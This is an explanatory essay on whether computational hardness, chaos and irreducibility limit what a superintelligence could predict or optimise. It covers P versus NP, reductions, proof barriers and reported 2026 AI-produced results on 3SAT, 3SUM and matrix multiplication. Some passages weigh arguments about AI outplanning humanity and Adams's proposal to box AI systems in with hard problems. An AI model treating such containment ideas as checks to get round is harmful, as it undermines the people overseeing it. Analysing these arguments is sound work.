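# Computational hardness, chaos and irreducibility as limits on what any reasoner can predict or optimize

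## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

Computational hardness, chaos and computational irreducibility limit any *reasoner*, meaning any person, group or machine that predicts or chooses. Many problems are computationally hard, meaning that every known method for solving them becomes extremely slow as the problem grows. In a chaotic system, an error too small to measure grows until it ruins the forecast. Some processes also seem to be computationally irreducible, meaning that they have no shortcut and the only way to learn their outcome is to run or simulate them from start to finish.

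Some people who doubt that artificial intelligence could endanger humanity argue that a machine might become far more intelligent than any human and still face the same limits that computational hardness, chaos and irreducibility place on human prediction and optimization.

### The claim

Keith Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, argues from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how many steps it takes to solve a problem. He objects that nobody can prove theorems about "intelligence", compute bounds on it or test for it, so talk of superintelligence rests on intuitions about what "smart" means. Hardness, however, is defined as a property of the problem, so it stays the same however clever the solver is. His examples are finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities (the travelling salesman problem), finding true-or-false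 values that make a logical formula true, and packing the most valuable load into a bag with a weight limit. Adams suggests that engineers could deliberately box AI systems in with hard problems, as cryptographers do with eavesdroppers, and he expects that many such boxes already exist in nature. He also concludes that fears of superintelligence are too hard to falsify to justify halting AI research.

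Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson's *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023) argues from physics. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of every body at one instant, and could therefore see the future as plainly as the past. Heninger and Johnson reply that nobody ever has exact starting data. Instruments have finite precision, theories and numerical methods introduce errors, and quantum mechanics leaves some uncertainty. In a chaotic system, these small uncertainties grow until they are as large as the quantity being predicted. Heninger has worked through the example of a pinball machine. Prediction then has what they call a "low ceiling", meaning that even a reasoner with unlimited memory and computing power would do it badly. Tic-tac-toe also leaves no room to improve on human play, but only because people already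 play it almost perfectly. Heninger and Johnson suspect that parts of human behaviour have a low ceiling, which would make people harder to manipulate.

Neither essay sets its case out in steps. Put together, they give something like this:

1. Much of what a reasoner must do to get its way in the world, such as planning, designing things and foreseeing what people will do, involves a hard problem, a chaotic system or an irreducible process.
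2. No reasoner can solve large cases of a hard problem exactly in a reasonable time, forecast the exact state of a chaotic system for long, or learn how an irreducible process ends with much less work than running it.
3. These are facts about the problems and the systems, so more intelligence does not change them.
4. A superintelligence would therefore be only slightly better than people at such tasks.
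5. Being only slightly better at them would give it only slightly more power.
6. So the picture of a machine that outplans all of humanity is wrong, or badly exaggerated.

Adams accepts nearly all of this argument, but Heninger and Johnson do not. They grant that many tasks leave ample room to exceed human performance, and that even in a chaotic system the long-run statistics often stay predictable when the exact course of events does not. They add that a superintelligence might find patterns in the chaos that people have missed. The novelist Ramez Naam made an older version of the argument, about machines that design better machines, and the essayist Gwern Branwen answered it in *Complexity no Bar to AI*.

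The claims about what no reasoner can do are mathematical, or at least mathematics bears on them. The argument also claims that a superintelligence would be only slightly better than people. This compares two reasoners, and a limit on both does not by itself determine how far apart they are.

### What the reasoner lacks

People on both sides of the argument confuse the three limits. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on the questions a superintelligence could not answer, distinguishes them roughly by what the reasoner is missing.

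A computationally hard problem can take more steps to solve than a reasoner can carry out, even when the reasoner has all the relevant information. For example, a dispatcher planning 500 deliveries may know every distance to the metre. Those distances determine the best route, but finding it may take too much computation.

Chaos is deterministic motion in which small differences at the start grow exponentially. Anyone predicting a chaotic system lacks exact information about its present state. A bigger computer would follow the equations more accurately, but it would still start from slightly wrong values.

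A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome with much less work than running it step by step. Even a reasoner that knows the rules and the starting state exactly, and can compute every step, has no shortcut. A computer that runs through the steps faster than the real process does can still predict the outcome, but a slower one will finish only after the outcome has occurred.

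These limits can overlap. A weather forecaster has imperfect measurements and also has to step through the equations hour by hour. But the remedies differ, so it matters which limit is causing the difficulty in a given case.

### Instances, running time and the meaning of "fast"

Hardness requires the most terms to define. In complexity theory, a *problem* is a family of questions, and an *instance* is one member of it. For example, finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities is a problem, and a particular list of cities with the distances between them is an instance. The *running time* of a method is the number of elementary steps it takes, as a function of the size of the instance. Theorists usually measure that size as the number of symbols needed to write the instance down, and call it *n*.

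Two instances of the same size can differ enormously in difficulty, so giving a single running time for that size requires a convention. The *worst-case* time is the largest number of steps the method takes on any instance of size *n*. The *average-case* time is the typical number of steps on instances drawn from a stated distribution, and it can change considerably with the distribution. This is one reason theorists usually quote the worst case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory*, the worst case is in many circumstances the more reliable measure of difficulty, unless one makes fairly specific assumptions. But a problem that is very hard in the worst case can be easy on nearly every instance anyone wants solved. Adams's proposal to box in an AI system requires problems that are hard on typical instances, which worst-case hardness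 does not guarantee.

A method runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. For *n* = 100, a method that takes n^2 steps needs 10,000, and one that takes n^3 needs a million. A method runs in *exponential time* if its number of steps is multiplied by some constant factor each time *n* goes up by one. If that factor is 2, the number of steps for *n* = 100 has 31 digits.

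Theorists treat "polynomial" as a stand-in for "fast", though the two don't always match. A method that takes n^1000 steps is polynomial but useless, while one that takes 1.0000001^n steps is exponential but fast enough for any instance anyone will meet. In his survey *P ?= NP*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2017) grants that this would be a strong objection if such methods were common, but he points out that they are rare. Most of the polynomial-time problems that people care about have methods with a small power, such as n^2 or n^3. Most of the problems with no known polynomial-time method took exponential time, with a base well above 1, by any method known when he wrote. The choice also has theoretical advantages. A fixed number of polynomial-time methods run in sequence, each on the output of the last, still takes polynomial time, and the category is the same for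 every ordinary type of computer.

### P, NP and NP-hard

In 1955, the mathematician John Nash conjectured in a letter to the US National Security Agency that breaking a good cipher takes exponentially many steps. The next year, Kurt Gödel asked John von Neumann a related question about finding proofs. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin gave the question its modern form in the early 1970s, which concerns two classes of yes-or-no problems.

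*P* is the set of problems that some method can solve in polynomial time. *NP* is the set of yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. One example is whether there is a round trip through a given set of cities shorter than 5,000 kilometres. If there is, the route itself is the proof, because a computer can add up the distances and compare the total with 5,000. The problem belongs to *NP* however hard the route is to find. *NP* does not require a short proof when the answer is no.

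Everything in P is also in NP, since a computer that can solve a problem quickly needs no help to check the answer. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same. Most theorists believe they differ, but nobody has proved it. If they do differ, the limit would apply to all ordinary digital computing and, Aaronson adds, plausibly to human brains. It would not automatically apply to quantum computers, and the claim that some problems in NP are hard for them too is a stronger conjecture.

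A *reduction* from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time translation of every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. A fast method for B therefore gives a fast method for A, because you can translate any instance of A into one of B and solve that. A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it, and *NP-complete* if it is both NP-hard and in NP.

Cook proved that every problem in NP can be quickly translated into a single problem, *SAT*. SAT is the problem of deciding whether a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not" can be made true by some setting of those variables. Dave Mount (2025) outlines the proof in the lecture notes *NP-Completeness*. If a problem is in NP, a fast program can check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. The program runs on circuits, and a formula can describe what the circuits do. The formula is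 very long, but because the program is fast, its length grows only polynomially with the size of the input. Its variables stand for the unknown proof, and some setting satisfies it exactly when there is a proof that the program would accept. A fast method for SAT would therefore find round trips, timetables, decryption keys and anything else that a computer can quickly recognise.

Cook's result also covers *3SAT*, in which the formula is a series of clauses joined by "and". Each clause has three terms joined by "or", and each term is a variable or its negation. If each clause has only two terms, the problem is in P.

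Adams defines NP-complete problems more loosely, as ones whose answers are easy to check and for which nobody knows an efficient method. A problem could meet that definition merely because few people have worked on it. The definition leaves out the reductions between NP-complete problems, which make the idea strong because an efficient method for any one of these problems would yield an efficient method for all of them.

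### One reduction in full

Mount's example of a reduction turns formulas into instances of the independent set problem, which can be described in terms of a party. A host has a list of acquaintances, some of whom dislike each other, and wants to know whether they can invite *k* of them without including two who don't get along. If each person is a point and a line joins each pair who don't get along, the problem is to determine whether there are *k* points with no line between any two of them.

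Take a formula with two clauses:

(a or b or c) and (not-a or not-b or c)

There is one guest for each term in each clause, so six guests in all. Two rules determine which guests are enemies. First, all three guests from the same clause are enemies of one another, which gives three enmities in each clause. Second, any guest who stands for a variable is an enemy of any guest who stands for its negation. This adds two more enmities, one between *a* in the left-hand clause and *not-a* in the right-hand one, and one between *b* and *not-b*. The two guests named *c* are not enemies. There are eight enmities altogether. The number *k* equals the number of clauses, which is two.

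The host can invite two guests who are not enemies, but they must come from different clauses, because guests from the same clause are always enemies. There are nine such pairs. Two are ruled out because *a* is an enemy of *not-a* and *b* is an enemy of *not-b*, so seven work. One of the seven is *a* from the left-hand clause with *not-b* from the right-hand one. This pair corresponds to making *a* true and *b* false, which makes both clauses true whatever the value of *c*.

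The same recipe works for a formula of any length, and Iozzi and Trevisan (2023) give the short proof in both directions. If some setting of the variables makes the formula true, then every clause contains at least one true term, and the host can invite one such guest from each clause. No two of these guests are enemies, because they come from different clauses and a variable and its negation can't both be true. Conversely, if the host has found *k* guests with no enemies among them, exactly one comes from each clause. Making all their terms true gives every clause a true term, and it never produces a contradiction because a term and its negation would be enemies.

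The translation treats every term alike, so it can be done without knowing whether the formula can be true. It turns a formula with 1,000 clauses into 3,000 guests, with about 4.5 million pairs that a laptop can check in a moment. A fast method for choosing guests would therefore also be a fast method for 3SAT and, by Cook's theorem, for every problem in NP, which makes choosing the guests an NP-hard problem.

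Adams counts "settled theorems" among the merits of hardness, and reductions like this one are settled. They show that thousands of problems, from scheduling to packing to logic, either all have polynomial-time methods or all lack them, but they don't show that any of these problems is hard. The running times can still differ a good deal from one problem to another, because a translation may make the instance much larger.

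### What exhaustive search costs

The simplest way to solve a formula with *n* variables is to try all 2^n settings. With 100 variables, there are about 1.3 × 10^30 settings. A machine that checked 10^18 settings a second, about the rate at which the largest supercomputers do single arithmetic operations, would take about 40,000 years.

A faster machine helps little when a method takes 2^n steps to handle n variables. Because 2^10 is 1,024, a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more variables in the same time, and one a million times faster about twenty more. If the method took n^3 steps instead, the thousandfold faster machine could handle instances ten times as large. The strongest intuition behind the argument is that when the number of steps grows exponentially, a huge difference in power between two reasoners makes only a small difference to the size of the problems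 they can solve.

But trying every case is only one method, and the time it takes is only an upper bound on the time the problem requires. John D. Cook (2026; not the Cook of the theorem), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, points to a method for 3SAT that Burkhard Monien and Ewald Speckenmeyer published in 1985. It replaces the factor of 2 with the golden ratio, about 1.618. On 100 variables, this reduces 1.3 × 10^30 cases to about 8 × 10^20, and at the same 10^18 a second, the 40,000 years become roughly 13 minutes. That is a far greater speedup than a machine a million times faster would provide. The growth is still exponential, however, and at 200 variables the method would need some 20 million billion years.

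Chaos limits prediction in a similar way. *The Structure of Opacity* describes an idealised billiard table on which each collision multiplies a small error in the angle by ten. A player who knew the starting angle to one part in 10^100 could no longer predict the ball's path after about a hundred collisions, and measuring the angle a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only three collisions. Heninger and Johnson make the general point that better measurement of a chaotic system brings only logarithmic returns.

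A better method can shrink the factor of 2 in exhaustive search, because that factor comes from the method. But the factor of ten by which errors grow on the billiard table comes from the table itself, and a mathematician can't slow that growth by thinking harder.

### Which of these limits can new mathematics move?

In April 2026, Adams admitted that nobody had proved P and NP to be different, but he considered this a very small gap in the argument. Six months later, OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. This hypothesis says that 3SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables, and most experts had believed it because they mistook a limit of the methods they knew for a limit of the problem. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that the exponent in the new method's running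 time grows slightly more slowly than the number of variables. That is still far from polynomial time. P versus NP remains open, and the result gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating tours into 3SAT makes the formulas too large.

Mathematics can also strengthen a limit. In the same month, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the result as implying that, for a range of optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to find even an approximate answer slightly better than the one a standard technique gives.

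The position is less clear for irreducible processes. *The Structure of Opacity* concedes that, for any given natural system, the absence of a shortcut is expected but not proven, and that not knowing of a shortcut usually doesn't settle whether one exists. For chaotic systems, better mathematics can improve the statistics and make better use of the data, but it cannot supply measurements that nobody has made.

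The argument depends on the premise that more intelligence does not change these limits. But more intelligence could help a reasoner find a better method or prove that none exists. So we have to ask whether each of the three limits lies in the problem itself or only in the best methods found so far.

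## How firm is the assumption that NP-hard problems cannot be made easy?

Nobody has proved that NP-hard problems lack fast methods. Mathematicians have proved this for some other problems without relying on unproved assumptions, and the proof helps explain why P versus NP is so much harder to settle.

### Problems that provably take exponential time

In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the *time hierarchy theorem*. Roughly, a computer with more time can solve more problems. In particular, a computer can solve some problems in exponential time but not in polynomial time.

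The proof constructs such a problem, D. Its input is the text of a computer program, *n* symbols long. We solve it by running the program on its own text for up to 2^n steps. If the program stops within that time and answers yes, the answer to D is no. Otherwise, the answer is yes. This procedure solves D in exponential time.

Suppose someone writes a polynomial-time program Q that solves D, and runs Q on its own text. Q stops in fewer than 2^n steps if n is large enough, and the programmer can increase n by adding comments. The correct answer is then the opposite of whatever Q answers, so Q gets its own text wrong. The argument assumes nothing else about how Q works, so it covers every polynomial-time program that a person or machine could write.

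Chess, unlike D, is not an artificial problem. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess on an *n*-by-*n* board, with more pieces as the board grows, is at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time. They showed how to translate any instance of such a problem into a position in which White can force a win exactly when the answer is yes. A polynomial-time method for judging positions would therefore solve D in polynomial time, which is impossible. Their version omits the rule that makes a game a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so a game can last exponentially long.

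The theorem doesn't apply to the ordinary 8-by-8 board, because its size is fixed and a large enough table could list the best move in every position. Chess programs also beat every human player despite the theorem, and they do so without solving the game.

The same trick does not separate P from NP, because nobody knows how to put D in NP. That would require a short, quickly checkable proof of what a program does over 2^n steps. Every problem in P is in NP, and every problem in NP can be solved in exponential time, since a computer can try all the possible short proofs. We know that P is smaller than the class of problems solvable in exponential time. So either P is smaller than NP or NP is smaller than that class, and most theorists expect both.

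### Why most theorists believe that P and NP differ

The main evidence for the assumption is that researchers in fields as different as logic and logistics have spent half a century looking for fast methods for thousands of NP-complete problems without finding one. A fast method for any one of these problems would have settled the question.

Aaronson's *The Scientific Case for P≠NP* defends that belief against people who call it a fashionable dogma. Researchers keep finding fast methods for restricted or approximate versions of hard problems, and keep proving that slightly more demanding versions are NP-hard. In many cases the two kinds of result meet at the same boundary, but they have never crossed it, although a single crossing would prove that P equals NP. One of Aaronson's arguments is that this would be a strange coincidence if the classes were equal. The consensus is not unanimous,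 since the complexity theorist Richard Lipton advocates agnosticism.

### Why nobody has proved it

A proof that P differs from NP must rule out every polynomial-time program, including programs that don't seem to search for anything. In *Respect the P v NP Problem*, Lance Fortnow (2026) gives an example from Bill Gasarch. The task is to decide whether a network contains *k* points that are all linked to one another. The program computes a list of numbers from the network, called its eigenvalues, and answers yes if two of them in prime-numbered places differ by more than 1/k. This program doesn't work, but a proof must exclude it and infinitely many others that are just as odd.

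A commenter correctly replied that the infinite number of candidate programs can't be the obstacle, since Alan Turing's short proof that no program can predict whether every program will halt also rules out infinitely many. The time hierarchy theorem does too. The obstacle is that the main methods for ruling out programs cannot settle P versus NP, as theorists have proved.

The oldest of these barriers is *relativization*, which Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay discovered in 1975. An oracle is a black box that programs can question, getting each answer in one step. The proof of the time hierarchy theorem still works when every program has the same oracle, because a program that simulates another can pass on its questions. Baker, Gill and Solovay described one oracle that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them differ. The oracle that separates them holds a hidden list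 of 2^n bits, and the task is to determine whether any bit is a 1. Anyone who knows where a 1 is can prove it with a single question, but finding it may take 2^n questions. An argument that works with every oracle would lead to the same conclusion for both of these, so it cannot settle whether P equals NP.

In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich described the *natural proofs* barrier. To prove that a problem is hard, researchers often look for a property that no function computed by a small circuit has, and then show that the problem has it. In the proofs that had worked by then, the property was fairly easy to test for, and most random functions had it. But cryptographers believe that small circuits can compute functions that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. A test for such a property would distinguish them, because most random functions would have the property and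 the cryptographers' functions would not. A proof that used such a property to show that SAT is hard would therefore provide a tool for breaking ciphers, so no such proof exists if the ciphers are as secure as cryptographers think.

Around 1990, theorists found a way past relativization. They turned logical formulas into polynomials, with multiplication in place of "and", and evaluated them at numbers other than 0 and 1. In 2008, Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that this technique isn't enough to settle P versus NP either. They let programs query an oracle for such polynomial values as well as for ordinary answers. The newer proofs still worked, but P again equaled NP with some oracles and not with others. They called this barrier *algebrization*.

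The three barriers do not make P versus NP unprovable, but a proof would have to use some fact about real computation that gets around all of them.

### What a proof would leave open

Adams considered the missing proof a very small gap in his argument. But even with the proof, there would be a larger gap between the theorem and any particular thing a reasoner wants to compute.

P ≠ NP would mean only that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time methods, which is a much weaker claim than that they require exponential time. It would still allow a method that takes n^(log n) steps, where the logarithm is to base 2. For *n* = 100, that is about 2 × 10^13 steps, which a machine doing 10^18 steps a second would finish in 20 microseconds. For *n* = 1,000, the same machine would need about 25,000 years. Exhaustive search over 1,000 variables would take about 10^301 steps.

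A proof of P ≠ NP would also not show that problems of any fixed size are hard, because statements about polynomial time concern what happens as *n* grows without end. P ≠ NP is logically compatible with a program that quickly solves every formula of up to a billion variables and slows down only after that. Nobody expects such a program, but the reasons for doubting it come from experience with known methods, not from P ≠ NP.

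### Does other hardware help?

Every ordinary computer can solve the same set of problems in polynomial time, so the obvious possible exception is the quantum computer. In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum method that searches N possibilities in about √N steps. A quantum computer assigns each possibility a number called an amplitude, and the chance of reading out a possibility is the square of its amplitude. Initially every amplitude is 1/√N. Each step of Grover's method raises the right answer's amplitude by about 2/√N, so that amplitude gets close to 1 after a number of steps proportional to √N.

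A formula with *n* variables has 2^n settings, so Grover's search takes about 2^(n/2) steps. A quantum computer as fast as an ordinary one could handle twice as many variables in the same time, but the number of steps would still grow exponentially. In 1997 Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani published a proof that no quantum method can do fundamentally better if it can only test one possibility after another, as with the oracle that hides a list of bits.

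Quantum computers can do much better than ordinary ones on some problems with a special structure, such as factoring. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a new result that makes the need for structure more precise. Suppose a computer must answer a yes-or-no question about an exponentially long list of random bits. A quantum computer might need to look at the list fewer times than an ordinary one, but for most lists the saving is at most polynomial. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed the conjecture in 2009, and most experts expected it to be true.

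Physics limits the number of steps as well, because a system's energy limits how quickly it can change state. In 2002 the physicist Seth Lloyd used this limit to estimate that all the matter and energy in the observable universe could have performed about 10^120 elementary operations since the Big Bang. Exhaustive search would use up all of those operations on a formula with only about 400 variables, since 2^400 is about 2.6 × 10^120.

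But Lloyd's number limits only the number of steps, and the method determines how many variables those steps can handle. With Grover's search, that many steps would be enough for about 800 variables. The 1985 method for 3SAT, in which each added variable multiplies the steps by 1.618, would reach about 570. By the end of the 2010s, theorists had reduced that factor to about 1.31, which is enough for roughly 1,000 variables. On 3SAT, then, decades of work on ordinary algorithms gained more than a quantum computer running plain Grover search would.

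### How much did new ideas gain for 3SUM and shortest paths?

In October 2026, AI systems made progress on several problems that people had failed to solve for decades. These results are the best test so far of whether more mathematical skill can make computationally hard problems easy.

Two of the problems were already in P, and the open question was the exact power of *n* in their running time. In *3SUM*, you want to know whether any three of *n* numbers add up to zero. The textbook method sorts the numbers and then, for each one, sweeps through the list once to look for a suitable pair, which takes about n^2 steps. In *all-pairs shortest paths*, you want the shortest distance between every two points of a network. The textbook method tries each of the *n* points as a stopover for each of the n^2 pairs, which takes about n^3 steps. People had sped up both methods a little, but never enough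 to lower the power of *n*. Theorists came to conjecture that nobody could, and based many other claims of hardness on this.

In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) solve 3SUM in n^1.9992 steps and all-pairs shortest paths in n^2.9995. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the underlying algorithm, which they then simplified and extended. Claude also verified the main results in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

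Both improvements come from a faster way to compute selected entries of a matrix product. Multiplying a tall, thin table of numbers with N rows and D columns by a short, wide one with D rows and N columns gives a product with N^2 entries. Each entry takes D steps to compute individually, so if you want only N^2/√D of them, computing them one by one takes N^2 × √D steps. The best methods for computing the whole product take about N^2 steps. Claude's algorithm computes just the wanted entries in N^2/D^0.063 steps, which is fewer than the number of entries in the product.

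It does this by adapting a method for multiplying thin matrices that Don Coppersmith published in 1982. Coppersmith's method uses an algebraic identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. The new algorithm leaves out every operation that contributes only to unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried the same idea with other identities and failed.

Other researchers had already shown how to translate 3SUM and shortest paths into this matrix problem, to argue that the matrix problem must be hard. Once Claude found a fast method for the matrix problem, those translations gave faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths. A method for comparing tree-shaped structures, such as the folds of RNA molecules, got faster in the same way. Earlier proofs had shown that 3SUM takes about n^2 steps for any method that learns about the numbers only through simple tests on three of them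 at a time. Those proofs do not apply to the new algorithm because it uses other operations.

The gains are tiny at any practical size. If we ignore constant factors, the new 3SUM method is about 1.7% faster on a billion numbers, and the shortest-path method is about 0.7% faster on a network of a million points. The 3SUM speedup would reach a factor of two only at 2^1250 numbers. In practice, the constant factors would probably outweigh these savings. Later work may improve the exponents, and *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (2026) already gives a simpler method. Still, although the conjectures were false, they give almost exactly the right running time for anything that people now want to compute.

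### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

3SAT is NP-complete, so progress on it matters more to the argument. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, implies that each extra variable multiplies the time needed to solve 3SAT by at least some fixed factor greater than 1. The algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic released in October 2026 show that there is no such minimum. Even for a factor as small as 1.000001, the new algorithms will beat that rate of growth on long enough formulas.

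Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains how Anthropic's version works. In outline:

1. Divide the formula into many groups of clauses, and make a table for each group that shows which settings of its variables satisfy it.
2. Require any two groups that share a variable to agree on its value. The number of solutions is then a sum over all the possible shared values, and calculating it directly takes exponential time.
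3. Rewrite the agreement conditions as a sum of simpler terms, some of them with minus signs, so that each term is cheap to calculate in an order of its own.
4. Merge the groups into larger ones and repeat.

Each round of this squares the number of groups that the algorithm can handle and, in the best version, divides the exponent by √2. Squaring a number doubles its logarithm, so repeated rounds divide the exponent by a factor proportional to the square root of the logarithm of the number of groups. For formulas whose number of clauses is proportional to the number of variables, the running time is roughly exp(n/√log n).

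For a million variables, √log n is about 3.7 (with natural logarithms), so if we ignore constants, the exponent falls from a million to about 270,000. The number of steps still has about 81,000 digits. For formulas with any number of clauses, the proved bound has an extra factor of log log n in the exponent, so the exponent falls by a factor of only about 1.4.

Even these savings have no practical use. Stefan Szeider calculated from OpenAI's own parameters, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that the algorithm is just exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. Majdoddin did a similar calculation for Anthropic's algorithm. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, its proved bound originally beat the best older methods only from about 2^33858 clauses. Majdoddin lowered this threshold to about 2^420, still far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms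 in the observable universe. Majdoddin also proved that for 3SAT in general, no algorithm built on the same grid pattern can beat the older methods below about 2^6000 variables, however well it is tuned, so a practical version would need another new idea.

*Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) extends the 3SAT result to any problem whose yes-answers a computer can check. If checking takes *t* steps, finding the answer takes at most about 2^(t/√log t), up to a constant in the exponent, compared with about 2^t for trying every possible proof. This confirms a conjecture by Lipton, who is agnostic about P versus NP. The bound fails when algorithms have access to a suitable oracle, so the proof gets past the relativization barrier. With such an oracle, an algorithm can only test one possibility after another, whereas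 a formula has internal structure that an algorithm can exploit. On large enough formulas, the new 3SAT algorithms take fewer steps than Grover's quantum search.

The new algorithms don't seem to help with the travelling salesman problem or with several others that *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists, mostly ones whose solution has to form a single connected piece. The natural way to express connectedness in a formula takes about n log n variables, and the extra logarithmic factor more than cancels the algorithms' speedup.

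*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. Under that hypothesis, no method can solve SAT in 2^(n^0.99) steps, or 2 to any other fixed power of *n* below 1, where *n* is the length of the formula. The new algorithms are consistent with it because their exponent, n/√log n, eventually exceeds n^0.99. Brunner and colleagues show that many hardness results based on ETH survive under the older hypothesis with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent. In case it fails, they also offer a series of weaker hypotheses that ends at P = NP. The table shows how far the new algorithms are from polynomial time, ignoring constants.

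| Running time for 3SAT | Steps for a million variables | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2^n | 2^1,000,000 | Exhaustive search |
| 2^(n/√log n) | about 2^270,000 | Roughly the new algorithms |
| 2^(n^0.75) | about 2^32,000 | The Satisfiability Hypothesis is false |
| n^(log n) | about 2^400 | P could still differ from NP |
| n^3 | about 2^60 | P equals NP |

No one has found a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem. But the refutation should make us somewhat less confident that an algorithm doesn't exist just because people have failed to find it. People had also failed for decades to find the subexponential algorithm for 3SAT. The case for P ≠ NP is stronger, because it rests on many more problems and because P ≠ NP is a much weaker claim. The 3SAT algorithm is far from threatening P ≠ NP, since it would save time only on formulas larger than the universe.

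### New proofs of hardness

More mathematical skill can also show that a limit is real. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that *VP ≠ VNP*, an arithmetic version of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979.

Valiant's conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the *determinant* is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. For larger tables, both are sums with a huge number of terms, one for each way of choosing one entry from every row and column. The only difference is that half the terms in the determinant have minus signs. Those signs allow much cancellation, and a computer can find the determinant of an *n*-by-*n* table in about n^3 steps. The best known method for the permanent takes about 2^n steps. Valiant conjectured that no circuit that only adds and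 multiplies can compute the permanent with a polynomial number of operations.

In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) compares the two proofs. Anthropic's shows that a circuit needs at least about exp((log n)^(4/3)) operations, while OpenAI's has a power of 5/4 instead of 4/3. Both bounds grow faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than 2^n. Anthropic's bound equals n^((log n)^(1/3)), which is about n^2.4 for a table with a million rows, ignoring constants. Just reading the table takes n^2 operations, so this lower bound, like the new upper bounds, gives little information about practical sizes.

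Theorists had regarded proving VP ≠ VNP as an easier first step toward P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, but it doesn't imply P ≠ NP. Valiant's circuits can't inspect individual digits, compare numbers or choose what to do next, as an ordinary program can.

A day after those proofs, OpenAI released another lower bound. The schoolbook method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes n^3 steps, and mathematicians had been lowering the exponent since the 1960s. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that many of Aaronson's colleagues were extremely confident that the lowest possible exponent was 2. OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4. Experts had overestimated the difficulty of 3SUM and 3SAT and underestimated that of matrix multiplication, so it is hard to say which way their intuitions about P versus NP are likely to be biased.

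### How near is a proof of P ≠ NP?

Aaronson had never expected it to be much easier to prove that the power exceeds 2 than to prove P ≠ NP, so the matrix result made him feel that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. In the same post, on 25 November, he wrote that he felt this "in my bones" for the first time.

Fortnow disagrees, and in June 2026 he predicted that he would not see a proof of P ≠ NP in his lifetime, whether from people, machines or both together. He argued that the only way we know to deal with polynomial-time programs in general is to simulate them, that relativization rules out a proof by simulation, and that every other approach had stalled on models of computation far weaker than such programs. He kept to the prediction in December, after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, in a post called *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*.

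Part of Fortnow's case from June is out of date. He reported that he couldn't get an AI to produce a complete Lean proof of even a trivial fact about P, but by the end of October OpenAI had published Lean proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture and of the refutation of ETH. His point about the lack of an approach is harder to dismiss. Both lower bounds that surprised Aaronson are about arithmetic programs, which can only use operations such as addition and multiplication. The natural proofs barrier is about circuits that work with individual bits, and nobody has established an equally firm version for arithmetic. The new techniques may therefore have succeeded where the known obstacles are weaker.

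What AI has failed to prove also gives Fortnow some support. In early October OpenAI tried its model on about 4,000 open problems and released 372 results. Aaronson noted in *The Mathocalypse* that these did not include P ≠ NP, "surely not for lack of trying", or several weaker statements that theorists expect to be true. Fortnow also suggests easier targets, such as proving that no method solves SAT in about n^2 steps. He thinks this should be vastly simpler than proving P ≠ NP but is still out of reach. An AI proof of this would be much better evidence for Aaronson's view than another result about arithmetic.

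## How close to the best answer can a solver get in reasonable time?

A proof that P differs from NP would rule out fast methods that find the exact optimum on every instance of an NP-hard problem. One reply to this argument from hardness is that nearly optimal answers are good enough and may be quick to find. A dispatcher with 500 deliveries, for example, would usually be happy with a route 1% longer than the shortest. This reply works very well for some NP-hard problems and hardly at all for others.

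Theorists measure a method by its *approximation ratio*, which is how close it comes to the best possible value on the instance where it does worst. In a maximisation problem, a ratio of 0.9 means the method always achieves at least 90% of the best value. In a minimisation problem, a ratio of 1.5 means its answer is never more than 1.5 times the best value.

### From packing a bag to finding a clique

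One of Adams's examples of hardness is the *knapsack* problem, which is to pack the most valuable load into a bag with a weight limit. The problem is NP-hard, but a solver can get within any chosen margin of the best load. It goes through the items one at a time and keeps a table of the lightest set of items that reaches each total value. If the values are long numbers, there are too many possible totals, so the solver rounds the values first.

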